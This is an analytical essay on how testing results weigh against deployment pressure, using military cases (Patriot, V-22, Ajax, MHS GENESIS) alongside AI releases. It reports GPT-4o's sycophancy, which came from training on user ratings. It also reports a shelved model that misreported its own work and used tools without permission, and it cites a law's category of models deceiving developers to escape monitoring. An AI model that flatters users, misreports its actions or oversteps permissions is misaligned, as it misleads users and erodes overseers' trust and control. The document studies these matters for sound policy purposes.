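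These steps may not slow the technology much. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate doesn't cover the hold on general release, whose value depends on how much misuse it prevents.

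### A model waiver

An AI company could adopt a standing list of tests for each stage of release and require a signed waiver whenever it starts a stage without one of them. Leaving a test unfunded would then still require a signature. The table gives a draft waiver for an invented example. The company's rules require 16 red teams to attack a new model for a month each before any outsider uses it. Four teams have finished, and none has succeeded, when attackers begin exploiting a flaw in software that stores patient records. Forty hospitals ask for the model to find the flaw in their own systems.

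| Part of the waiver | What the company must write | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | The unmet requirement and the results so far | Four of 16 attacks finished, none successful |
| Reason | The harm that waiting would cause; a launch date or a rival's release is not enough | Attackers are stealing patient records now |
| Users | Who gets the model, and the maximum number | 200 security staff at 40 hospitals |
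| Temporary protection | What the company will do in place of the test | Physical login keys, scans of the hospital's own network only, daily review of logs |
| Signatures | The chief executive and a safety officer outside the product team, with an outside evaluator's opinion attached | Both sign; the evaluator agrees but asks for faster log reviews |
| Notice | What the evaluator and a government AI institute receive before release, and the public within a week | The public notice leaves out technical details of the flaw |
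| Stop condition | Any result that ends access | One of the other 12 teams succeeds |
| Expiry | The date access ends; only the board can renew it, and only once | 45 days, enough for the remaining attacks and two weeks of analysis |

The entry on results should include a number. By the zero-failure formula, four unsuccessful attacks allow the company to claim with 80 per cent confidence that at least 67 per cent of similar attackers would fail. If all 16 attacks were unsuccessful, that figure would rise to 90 per cent. A figure of 67 per cent would be far too low for a public release, but here an attacker would first have to steal a hospital employee's login key or recruit an insider. The signatories can reasonably decide that the hospitals' need outweighs the remaining risk.

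Now suppose that on day 10 a rival releases a similar model to the public, and the sales department wants to do the same. The waiver covers only 200 people at 40 hospitals, so the company would need a new one for a wider release, and the rival's release would not be a sufficient reason to grant it. The company might lose a lot of money by waiting. It could still apply for a waiver for another group with an urgent need, such as the operators of water systems.

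On day 20 one of the remaining teams gets past the safeguards. Under the draft, the company must cut off all 40 hospitals, including some halfway through their repairs, which could expose more patients than it protects. The draft should instead require the company to stop opening new accounts at once and give the signatories 24 hours to decide whether to keep existing ones. If the attack would also work through a hospital's account, access should end. If not, the hospitals could have another week to finish, with a company employee approving each session.

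As written, the draft would also let a company sign a new waiver for a different 200 people every week and reach 10,000 in a year without completing the test, much as low-rate production of the F-35 grew to 990 aircraft. All waivers for one model should therefore share a single limit on users, and the company should publish the running total. The company should never use a waiver to publish a model's weights, because it could not recall the copies when the waiver expired.

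Nothing in the draft would stop the company from abolishing the whole procedure, as Anthropic did with its commitments to pause. The company could make this harder by announcing any change 60 days in advance and applying the old rules to every model already in testing.

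## What is learned after a system is in use

Some faults appear only after a system has been in use for months or has many users. In fiscal 2025 the Army tested a new radar warning receiver on two Apache helicopters, but the flight hours were too few to judge its reliability on long missions. DOT&E therefore advised the Army to keep collecting data on failures after fielding the receiver.

### From a complaint to a checked repair

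Suppose a sergeant on the brigade staff notices that enemy sightings vanish from the map at midnight and calls the help desk. The help desk ranks the report well above a complaint about the map's colours, because a commander could lose track of an enemy battalion. The contractor finds that the program deletes sightings when the date changes, and fixes the error. Testers then have a night shift use the new version past midnight.

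Pentagon rules cover each of these steps. Under the Department of Defense's software manual, a test plan must describe how staff will identify deficiencies and pass the serious ones upwards. Later tests are based partly on help desk reports and on faults that earlier tests missed. Testers also work with the programme manager on contract terms that require the contractor to test its repairs and show that they worked. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the department's general instruction on testing, provides for follow-on operational tests, which can check repairs independently. A new mission, a new environment or worsening performance can also prompt a follow-on test. Urgent purchases and middle-tier programmes are exceptions.

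In 1997 GAO reported that service and purchasing officials disputed the test office's power to require follow-on tests once full-rate production had begun.

The process can fail at the start if nobody records the fault. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. According to DOT&E, pilots have tended to under-report these resets, and the maintenance software can't log them automatically, so the reliability figures don't fully reflect the problem. DOT&E wants the replacement software to record every reset.

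The process of testing and fixing a system can also fail at the end. The managers of the system that issues the department's digital identity certificates fixed all but one of the known security problems in the part that serves computers and other devices. They did not run another operational cyber test of that part before the decision on full deployment. The repairs may well have worked, but no red team had tried to get past them under realistic conditions.

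### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error.

When a Patriot radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about 95 billionths of a second with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

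3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

At about 2,000 metres a second, a missile travels nearly 700 metres in that time. The table gives GAO's figures.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours. In the Gulf, most batteries stayed in one place. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their batteries, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received data from them showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. A Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a battery would reach that point after 20 hours.

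Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They confirmed the fault and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. When the Scud arrived four days later, the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

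The users' report, the diagnosis and the repair took only five days in all. Delivery took another ten because the Army had to arrange wartime transport. Crews could have avoided the fault without the new software if they had been ordered to restart the Patriot every eight hours. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the system's clock back to zero, so each battery would have been out of action for less than five minutes a day. The warning sent to crews failed because it gave no limit on running time and no instruction to restart. Officials had left these out because they were relying on a guess about how long crews ran the system. Data from American recorders might have corrected that guess, but commanders had declined to use the recorders for fear that they would shut the Patriot down.

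With an accurate clock, the battery could have tracked the Scud but might still have missed it. The Patriot's project manager put its success rate against Scuds at 70 per cent, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. Testers can get poor data even from a war if few people record what happens.

### The military's health record

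The Pentagon's electronic health record, MHS GENESIS, had a much slower feedback loop. Its managers installed it at four sites in Washington State in 2017, and testers evaluated it at three of them that autumn and winter. According to DOT&E, staff performed 56 per cent of 197 medical and administrative tasks satisfactorily and filed about 200 incident reports, three-quarters of them high priority. They rated its ease of use 37 out of 100, below the minimum acceptable score of 70. The test office issued an interim report without waiting for the fourth site, and judged the system neither effective nor suitable (DOT&E, 2018).

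The managers postponed the fourth test to make repairs, and closed 118 of the reports. At the last site, a larger hospital that used more of the system's functions, staff then performed 45 per cent of the tasks satisfactorily and filed 298 new reports. The hospital was a harder test, so the lower score doesn't prove that the repairs failed. But the number of closed reports was a poor guide to how many faults remained.

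Officials later sorted 388 open reports by cause. Only 10 per cent described software defects, while 25 per cent concerned how the system was set up and 32 per cent arose because users did not know how to do something. A developer that looked only for software defects would have missed most of the problems. DOT&E advised the managers to resolve all reports in the top two priority levels before installing the system anywhere else, and to run a follow-on test at the next sites.

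Wider deployment began in September 2019. It had 23 waves so that later hospitals could learn from earlier ones, according to Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. Each wave lasted 18 months and a new one started every three months, so five more would begin before the first ended. In early 2020 testers visited four facilities in California and Idaho, and DOT&E found the record effective for basic operations in conventional clinics. Overall, DOT&E judged the record partially effective but not suitable that year, and it notes that Congress then ordered a further assessment of training and of how the managers handled changes. Two years later DOT&E still considered the record "not yet survivable in a cyber-contested environment", according to Government Executive's *The Defense Health Record System Still Faces Cyber and Training Issues* (2022).

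By March 2024 every major military medical facility had the system. Defense Healthcare Management Systems' *DOD Healthcare Management System Modernization* (2025) reports 194,000 users in 3,800 facilities. In April, GAO (2024) reported that the department had rated a problem with the system's dental software as severe and decided to look for alternatives, but had no plan or schedule for doing so.

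### Reports that arrive after the decision

DOT&E's *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)* gives dates for the billing component, RevX, that show how a sound test can come too late. By April 2023, managers had added RevX to every site that already used the health record, and testers tried it in May. The test office's unfavourable report followed in February 2025, 21 months after the test and 11 months after the last major facility went live, so it could not delay the rollout at any major facility.

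The delay also made the findings harder to use. By then the managers had dealt with several of them, so a hospital reading the report could not tell which faults it still had. They planned another test for fiscal 2026 to find out. Testing earlier would not have solved everything. Even in May 2023, the testers couldn't collect data on insurance claims because staff were still clearing a backlog from the old system.

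Late reports still have some value. This one led DOT&E to recommend better training for front desk staff and new tools for correcting faulty claims, which would both help every hospital. Installing first was also easier to defend for billing than it would have been for prescriptions, because an office can usually correct a bill.

The test office had already shown that it could work faster. Its interim report on the health record system appeared about five months after the tests it covered. In June 2023, the office could have sent hospitals a two-page note, without reaching a final verdict on anything, saying that front desk staff were leaving out details the billing office needed. The note would have reached the facilities still waiting for the system.

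### What the law requires AI developers to report

California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to do so, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

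The difference in deadlines could matter. If a 15-day rule had applied when the Patriot office received the Israeli data, its report would have been due on 26 February, the day after the attack. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been due on 14 February. But SB 53 requires a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an authority within 24 hours.

However, neither law says how soon after reporting a fault the developer must repair it, or requires an independent tester to check the repair. A state office that received a report would also have to decide whether to warn anyone, and the Army's message of 21 February shows that a vague warning may achieve little.

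SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting. Its critical incidents include the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This threshold keeps a small state office from being overwhelmed by complaints about wrong answers. But the Pentagon's testers learn a lot from lesser reports, such as those about hospital staff who didn't know which button to press. A developer could keep a ranked list of all its incidents and let an outside evaluator read it.

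For now, developers learn about most faults from their own monitoring. Automated filters flag conversations about subjects such as weapons or hacking, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. Users can rate answers, and business customers complain when an update breaks their software.

### Three days in April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o shows how quickly use can reveal a model's faults. The company released the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples that weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

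OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had it back by the next morning, and the company expected to finish with paying users later that day. The Army had needed ten days to get its corrected software to Dhahran. OpenAI also had less to check because it was restoring a version people had already used, whereas a new repair can introduce new faults.

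The way the fault arose is less reassuring. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and gave too much weight to the "thumbs up" button. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings rewarded the flattery that OpenAI later had to remove. A small trial with users before the release also looked good, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

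The company noticed the problem because many people found the flattery absurd and said so in public. If the model had been only a little too agreeable, the ratings might have stayed high and the update in place. Restoring the old version also could not help someone who had quit a job or stopped taking medicine that weekend on the model's advice.

### What users can't or won't report

Many harms are much harder to see than flattery. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a day about medicines, and 1 answer in 10,000 gives a dangerous dose. That is 100 dangerous answers a day. If one person in 20 notices the error, and one in ten of those people reports it, the company would receive one report every two days. Staff would have to spot it among thousands of complaints about other things.

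Hospitals can have a similar problem with ordinary software. When MHS GENESIS detects certain errors in a doctor's order, such as a missing location, it sends the order to what the military calls the unknown queue. A patient who hears nothing about an appointment may think the clinic is busy. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) examined how well the department monitors and manages that queue.

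One remedy is to ask users directly. The Pentagon's programme for medical software in the field took part in 130 events with users in fiscal 2025 and met more than 1,500 service members, according to Defense Healthcare Management Systems' *DHMS FY2025 Year in Review* (2026). An AI company could likewise have doctors check a random sample of its model's medical answers each week. This would not uncover deliberate misuse, though, because a criminal who got working malicious code from a model would not report it.

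Monitoring can catch some of these people, but it conflicts with privacy. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce has good reason not to want the company's staff to read the conversation. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of what they send. If a fault appears in those customers' use, investigators will have as little to study as the Army had from its own Patriots. A program can protect privacy better by counting flagged conversations without showing them to anyone, but it will count only the kinds of trouble somebody thought to look for.

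### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this feedback. The copies run on other people's computers, so the developer can't see how they are used or switch them off. If it finds a fault, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install the correction. Someone who wants the faulty version for a harmful purpose will keep it, and may have already removed its safeguards.

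Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely and perhaps find faults the developer missed. It also lets a hospital test one version, keep it for years and run it without sending patients' data to anybody. Warnings and new versions will probably be enough to deal with common faults, such as bad arithmetic, because most users want the repair. They are close to useless against an ability such as helping to make a biological weapon. The developer has to test for that before it publishes the weights, while it can still withhold them.

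### When release can replace a test

A company that relies on users to reveal a model's harms can estimate how many people will be harmed before it learns of one. Suppose a new model seriously harms someone in 1 conversation out of 100,000, and the company first gives it to 10,000 people who have five conversations a day each. After six days, or about 300,000 conversations, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one such harm has occurred, and on average the model will have harmed three people. If the company hears of only one harm in ten, it will take about 60 days to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing of one, and by then the model will have harmed about 30 people on average.

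A general release would gather the evidence much faster. With 10 million conversations a day, the company would have the 3 million it needs in about seven hours. But if it then took three days to withdraw the model, another 300 people would be harmed. So a restricted stage is worth the wait, and the company should decide in advance whether it could justify the harm it expects during that stage. It could justify a minor harm, such as an embarrassing poem, but if it expects a death, it should look for the fault in a laboratory first.

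The table applies this reasoning to five cases.

| Case | Will someone notice and report it? | Can the developer correct every copy? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error | Only with good records | Yes, after days of transport | No |
| Errors in hospital bills | Usually, though often late | Yes | Mostly |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Many people did | Yes, in about a day | Partly |
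| Help with a biological weapon, from a model on the company's computers | The user will hide it | Yes | No |
| The same help from published weights | The user will hide it | No | No |

Early release with feedback can replace prior testing when the answer to all three questions is yes or nearly yes, and when the number of users stays small until the results are known. Billing software comes close to meeting these conditions, as do a chatbot's tone, ease of use and mistakes in tasks that people check anyway. Flattery is a borderline case, because the people it harms most may be the ones who enjoy it. Dangerous abilities do not meet the conditions, however quickly a company can withdraw a model, because a single successful use may be enough to cause a disaster.

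A company that relies on user feedback should also test whether its feedback system works. It could give a few hundred volunteers a version with a harmless planted fault, such as a wrong date in one answer out of 50, and measure how long the first report takes to reach an engineer. It could then time how long it takes to restore the old version. If no engineer has heard about the wrong dates after a week, the company has no reason to expect that users will alert it to a more dangerous error, such as a wrong drug dose.

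## When pressure to deploy overrode testing

Critics of the Pentagon and of AI companies often complain that systems are released on schedule despite bad test results. Here, pressure counts as overriding testing when decision-makers know that a result is bad or that an important one is missing, and go ahead for a reason other than the evidence, such as a deadline or a promise.

An official who reads a poor test report on a new radio but approves it after concluding that it still beats the old one has weighed the evidence, so the decision doesn't count as pressure overriding testing. A decision that does count can still turn out well.

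### Missile interceptors in Alaska

The United States made opposite decisions about the same missile defence system within two and a half years. The system fires interceptors from underground silos to hit long-range missile warheads in space. In August 2000 DOT&E made 50 recommendations for testing it, as GAO later recounted. Two of the first three attempts to hit a target had failed. On 1 September President Clinton put off deployment, saying he did not have enough confidence in the technology.

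On 17 December 2002 President Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the missile defence system in 2004. Another interceptor had missed its target six days earlier. Bush had already taken the United States out of the treaty that restricted such defences. His administration argued that a modest defence against North Korea was better than none, and that engineers could improve it once it was in place. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* opposed the plan and called for operationally realistic tests first.

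In 2004 GAO reported that no missile defense component due for fielding that September had been flight-tested in the form the forces would use. Cobra Dane, a critical radar, would not take part in a flight test before the deadline. The law requires the test director to report before full production, but GAO explained that the Missile Defense Agency fielded the system without ever making the formal production decision that would have required a report. Congress then ordered DOT&E to evaluate the system every year.

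The agency met its deadline, but GAO called the performance of the fielded system "uncertain and unverified". In the next two attempts to hit a target, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo. The fielded type first succeeded in September 2006. GAO's *Mixed Progress in Achieving Acquisition Goals and Improving Accountability* describes a longer-lasting disruption to production, which occurred because the agency had produced some interceptors before it finished testing them and the tests then exposed faults.

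No one has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so it is unknown how the early interceptors would have performed in an attack. Whether it was wise to field them depends largely on how likely an attack was before 2006, which flight tests could not have shown. But President Bush set the deployment date almost two years in advance and did not make it conditional on any test.

### The V-22 Osprey

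The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Pentagon approved low-rate production in April 1997, based largely on tests of aircraft from an earlier development programme. DOT&E called those tests "extremely artificial", and GAO's auditors pointed out that the aircraft tested did not represent the version then in development.

The full operational test followed in 1999 and 2000. In April 2000 an Osprey in the test crashed in Arizona, killing 19 Marines. That August the Department of Defense's inspector general examined deficiencies that the Navy had waived but its own test team considered major. The Navy agreed to cover them fully when it advised the official who would decide on production.

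The two sets of testers then disagreed. On 8 November the head of the Navy's test agency found the aircraft effective and suitable. DOT&E judged it effective but not suitable, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. On 30 November the US Marine Corps cited 118 improvements and expressed confidence that the Osprey was ready, in a press release titled *MV-22 ready for Full-Rate Production* (2000). Eleven days later a hydraulic leak and a software fault brought down another Osprey. The US House of Representatives heard at a hearing the following year that the two crashes had killed 23 Marines.

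The Pentagon postponed full-rate production of the Osprey. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* credits the delay to GAO's own findings, but it also summarises the department's reply, which said the department was waiting for a review panel and the inspector general. The secretary of defence had set up the panel because of the December crash, so the crash probably did more to delay production than any auditor or tester. The panel found nothing inherently wrong with the design, but recommended building as few aircraft as possible while engineers repaired a long list of faults. The Osprey did well in a second operational test in 2005, and full-rate production began that autumn.

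The 1997 decision is the clearer case of pressure overriding testing, because officials started production knowing how little the tests had shown. The Marines badly wanted to replace their Vietnam-era helicopters. Nobody can say what the department would have decided in December 2000 if the second aircraft had landed safely.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast American warship designed to carry interchangeable equipment for hunting mines, submarines or small boats. The Navy ordered two competing designs and planned to choose one. In late 2010 it asked Congress for permission to buy ten of each instead. Both shipbuilders had offered low fixed prices, and the offers were about to expire. Congress agreed in December, and the Navy signed the contracts that month.

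Neither design of the ship had completed its full operational test, and much of the interchangeable equipment was years from being ready. DOT&E soon warned in its annual reports that the ship was not expected to keep its mission capability after a significant hit in combat. In 2013 GAO urged the Pentagon to slow its purchases until the Navy had finished important tests. The Navy replied, correctly, that stopping would raise the price of each ship and harm the shipyards.

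The results later had some effect. In 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, cut the planned purchase from 52 ships to 32, partly because he doubted that the ship could survive against an advanced enemy. Two years later the Navy abandoned an underwater drone for finding mines after it kept breaking down in tests. But Congress kept adding ships, and the Navy ended up with 35. It retired one of them, the *Sioux City*, in 2023, less than five years into a planned life of 25.

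The Navy bought 20 cheap ships with unproven equipment because the discount depended on volume. Buying only four might have been a reasonable risk.

### Ajax

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics makes for the British Army. The Ministry of Defence expected design and manufacture to overlap by three years and four months, but by December 2021 they had overlapped by seven years and nine months, according to the National Audit Office (2022). General Dynamics had built 324 of 589 hulls, although in September 2021 the Army was still using the vehicles under 27 restrictions, 22 of them for safety.

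The Ajax vehicles were noisy and vibrated enough to risk injuring their crews. In a statement reproduced by the UK Defence Journal, a minister told Parliament that the noise and vibration exceeded the legal limit, and blamed repeated failures to act on warnings from experts and soldiers, including a safety notice from December 2018. In 2023 the lawyer Clive Sheldon reported that optimism had distorted senior people's thinking and that staff were reluctant to pass concerns upwards. BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* quotes the minister responsible as saying that the project had "turned the corner".

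According to an MP in a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Army approved "initial operating capability" for Ajax on 15 September 2025, meaning that a first squadron was ready to deploy. The defence minister Luke Pollard still had to agree. The day before he did, he asked five senior people, including the head of the Army, whether Ajax was safe. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they assured him the problems were in the past. He announced the milestone on 5 November.

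On 22 November, about 30 soldiers on an exercise reported symptoms from noise and vibration, and Pollard (2025) told Parliament about them four days later. He stopped training with the vehicles, and then trials. In January he withdrew the declaration, and the official in charge of the programme lost their job. Pollard said that briefings to ministers had not reflected the full breadth of the safety risks (Markson, 2026). In April, Pollard (2026) reported that Army investigators had attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors rather than a single cause.

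The ministry published an independent review by the engineer Jonathan Simcock on 30 November 2026. He found the vehicles of November 2025 "unreliable, impractical to train on, hard to operate, and difficult to maintain". He also found many of the failings Sheldon had described, although the leadership had changed completely since. But he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers (Fox and Lion, *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review*, 2026).

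Ajax was an unusual override because Pollard asked the right question and acted on the answer. The pressure affected people below him, who softened bad news a little each time they passed it on. The contract added to the pressure. In a passage the MP read out, the ministry said the contract had rewarded production milestones, so General Dynamics kept building vehicles while technical problems remained. Britain has no test office that must report to Parliament before full production. The director of such an office could have told Pollard what the soldiers knew, regardless of what the generals believed.

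The headlines about the review exaggerated the increase in cost. The ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget the same day, taking the total above £8 billion, but most of the new money pays for long-term maintenance that it says it had always planned. The rest pays for improvements such as an automatic track tensioner.

### A gun and a headset

The Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect armoured units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army began buying it before realistic tests, and had spent about $1.8 billion by 1985. Congress then made further money depend on operational test results, which the new test office, DOT&E, helped to assess. DOT&E concluded that the gun was better than the one it would replace, but did not protect friendly forces adequately and was too often out of order. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled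 it in August 1985, saying that the small improvement was not worth the extra cost.

By then, Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, and critics in Congress and the press had ridiculed the weapon for years. The test gave Weinberger a strong reason to cancel a program that had already lost many of its supporters.

A more recent example is the Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft adapted from a commercial product to show soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of friendly troops. In March 2021 the Army signed a contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, before any full operational test. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army could waste that money if soldiers would not use the headset.

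In an operational test that summer, most of the soldiers reported at least one problem such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. DOT&E also reported that the soldiers hit fewer targets, and hit them more slowly, with the headsets than with their existing equipment. Congress refused nearly all of a $400 million request for more headsets and put $40 million into a redesign. The Army had already accepted 5,000 headsets, which it kept for training and development.

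Congress controlled the funding in both cases and used that control before most of the purchase had been made. The headset's faults were also easy to explain to a politician, because a soldier who feels sick can't fight. A finding that a ship might not survive a hit is just as serious but much easier to doubt.

### Kinds of pressure

The table applies the definition to each decision.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Main pressure | Did pressure override testing? |
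|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 2002 | No realistic flight test | A threat, then a date promised by the president | Yes |
| V-22 low-rate production, 1997 | Tests of unrepresentative aircraft | Ageing helicopters | Probably |
| Littoral Combat Ship, 2010 | No full operational test of either design | Prices about to expire | Yes |
| Ajax, 2025 | Faults that soldiers knew of and the minister did not | Years of delay and money already spent | Yes, below the minister |
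| Sergeant York, 1985 | Poor operational test | $1.8 billion already spent | No |
| Headset, 2022 | Poor operational test | A contract worth up to $21.9 billion | No |

A threat is the best reason to deploy before testing is finished, because it is the only pressure that lets officials compare the lives lost by waiting with the lives a fault could take. Suppose a new vehicle would save 20 lives a month and a full test would take six months. An additional 120 people would die during the test, so the delay would be justified only if the test prevented a fault that would kill at least that many.

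In 2007, roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq every week, and the Pentagon ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles before operational testing was complete. Many troops travelled in Humvees, whose flat floors took the full force of a blast from below. The mine-resistant vehicles had a V-shaped hull that deflected the blast, a design other armies had used for decades. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them the department's top purchasing priority, and officials bought from several manufacturers at once.

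By the same standard, this was an override, though a reasonable one. Testers first checked that the vehicles protected troops from blasts and bullets, which was the most urgent need. They later found that many models rolled over too easily and were hard to get out of, and the manufacturers changed later batches. Buying several models also limited the harm that one bad model could do.

Even so, the vehicles may have done less good than their supporters thought. Gates credited them with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that they had protected soldiers no better than cheaper vehicles with medium armour, although both were much safer than lightly protected ones. If so, the Pentagon was right to hurry but could have bought cheaper vehicles.

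A budget deadline is a weaker reason to override testing, because the people who set it can often move it. The Navy's shipbuilders had already extended their offers once. A longer extension might have cost money, but the Navy could have compared that with the cost of repairing or retiring 20 ships.

Political promises are harder to change, since a leader who breaks one looks weak. A leader can avoid this problem by promising to test a weapon by a certain date instead of promising a working weapon by then.

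Money already spent should not affect the decision to continue a project. Weinberger could not recover the $1.8 billion by building more guns. But officials who have defended a project for years find that hard to accept. Cancelling a project also has future costs, such as compensation for the contractor and the loss of skilled workers, and an honest account lists these separately from the money already spent.

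### Shorter tests at AI companies

AI companies publish much less about their decisions than the Pentagon's auditors do about weapons, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and former staff. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Some staff complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

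The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4. One of them said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can make up for some lost time. Suppose a red team has an even chance of finding a certain fault in 60 days, and has the same chance of finding it each day until it does. In seven days its chance is only 1 − 0.5^(7/60), or about 8 per cent. For an even chance in a week, the company would need about nine such teams working independently. Automated attackers might well provide that much effort for faults they know how to look for, but they help less with faults that people notice only after using a model for weeks.

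If the Post's account is right, GPT-4o probably meets the definition, because OpenAI set the launch date before it had the test results. But nobody has published a bad result that the company ignored, and the week of tests may have been enough for a model that was not much more capable than its predecessor.

Some AI developers have released models before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after releasing the model. In 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it initially described as experimental, and xAI took 42 days for Grok 4. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

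A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since writing takes time. But users couldn't check the company's judgement until the report came out, and by then the company could have learned from users which faults to mention. The transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires should make such delays rarer.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care and that frontier AI needs the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

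Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) lists a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one of his examples.

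He is right that learning from failures requires some failures to happen. Learning that way may be acceptable for a flattering chatbot, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent will break into another company's computers. His account deserves weight because he wrote the reports himself. But he complains mainly about a culture rather than a particular result that executives ignored, so his account is better evidence of pressure to deploy than of executives overriding tests. Simcock's finding that replacing all the leaders on Ajax did not fix the problem gives some support to the emphasis on culture.

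### The model OpenAI did not release

Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.

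*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done. She said it would also continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, and that this too was worse than before.

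By the standard used for weapons, OpenAI put the test results ahead of the pressure to deploy. It also gave up less than the Army did when Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, because the Army had no new anti-aircraft gun ready. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. Its customers therefore already had a recent model, and within ten weeks it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. A company that releases a model every few weeks loses little by dropping one. Its willingness to do so will really be tested when the unsafe model is the only one it has that can compete with a rival's.

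OpenAI had also postponed an earlier release, a model with published weights, in July 2025 to run more safety tests. It released the model in August. The delay shows that a launch date can move, although OpenAI did not report any bad results. Anthropic is similarly holding back general releases until its misuse filters improve.

### How often pressure wins

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often officials buy weapons despite bad or missing test results. The rate cannot be estimated from the famous cases, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Parliament orders an inquiry when soldiers fall ill, but not when a radio arrives six months late because testers found a fault and the maker fixed it.

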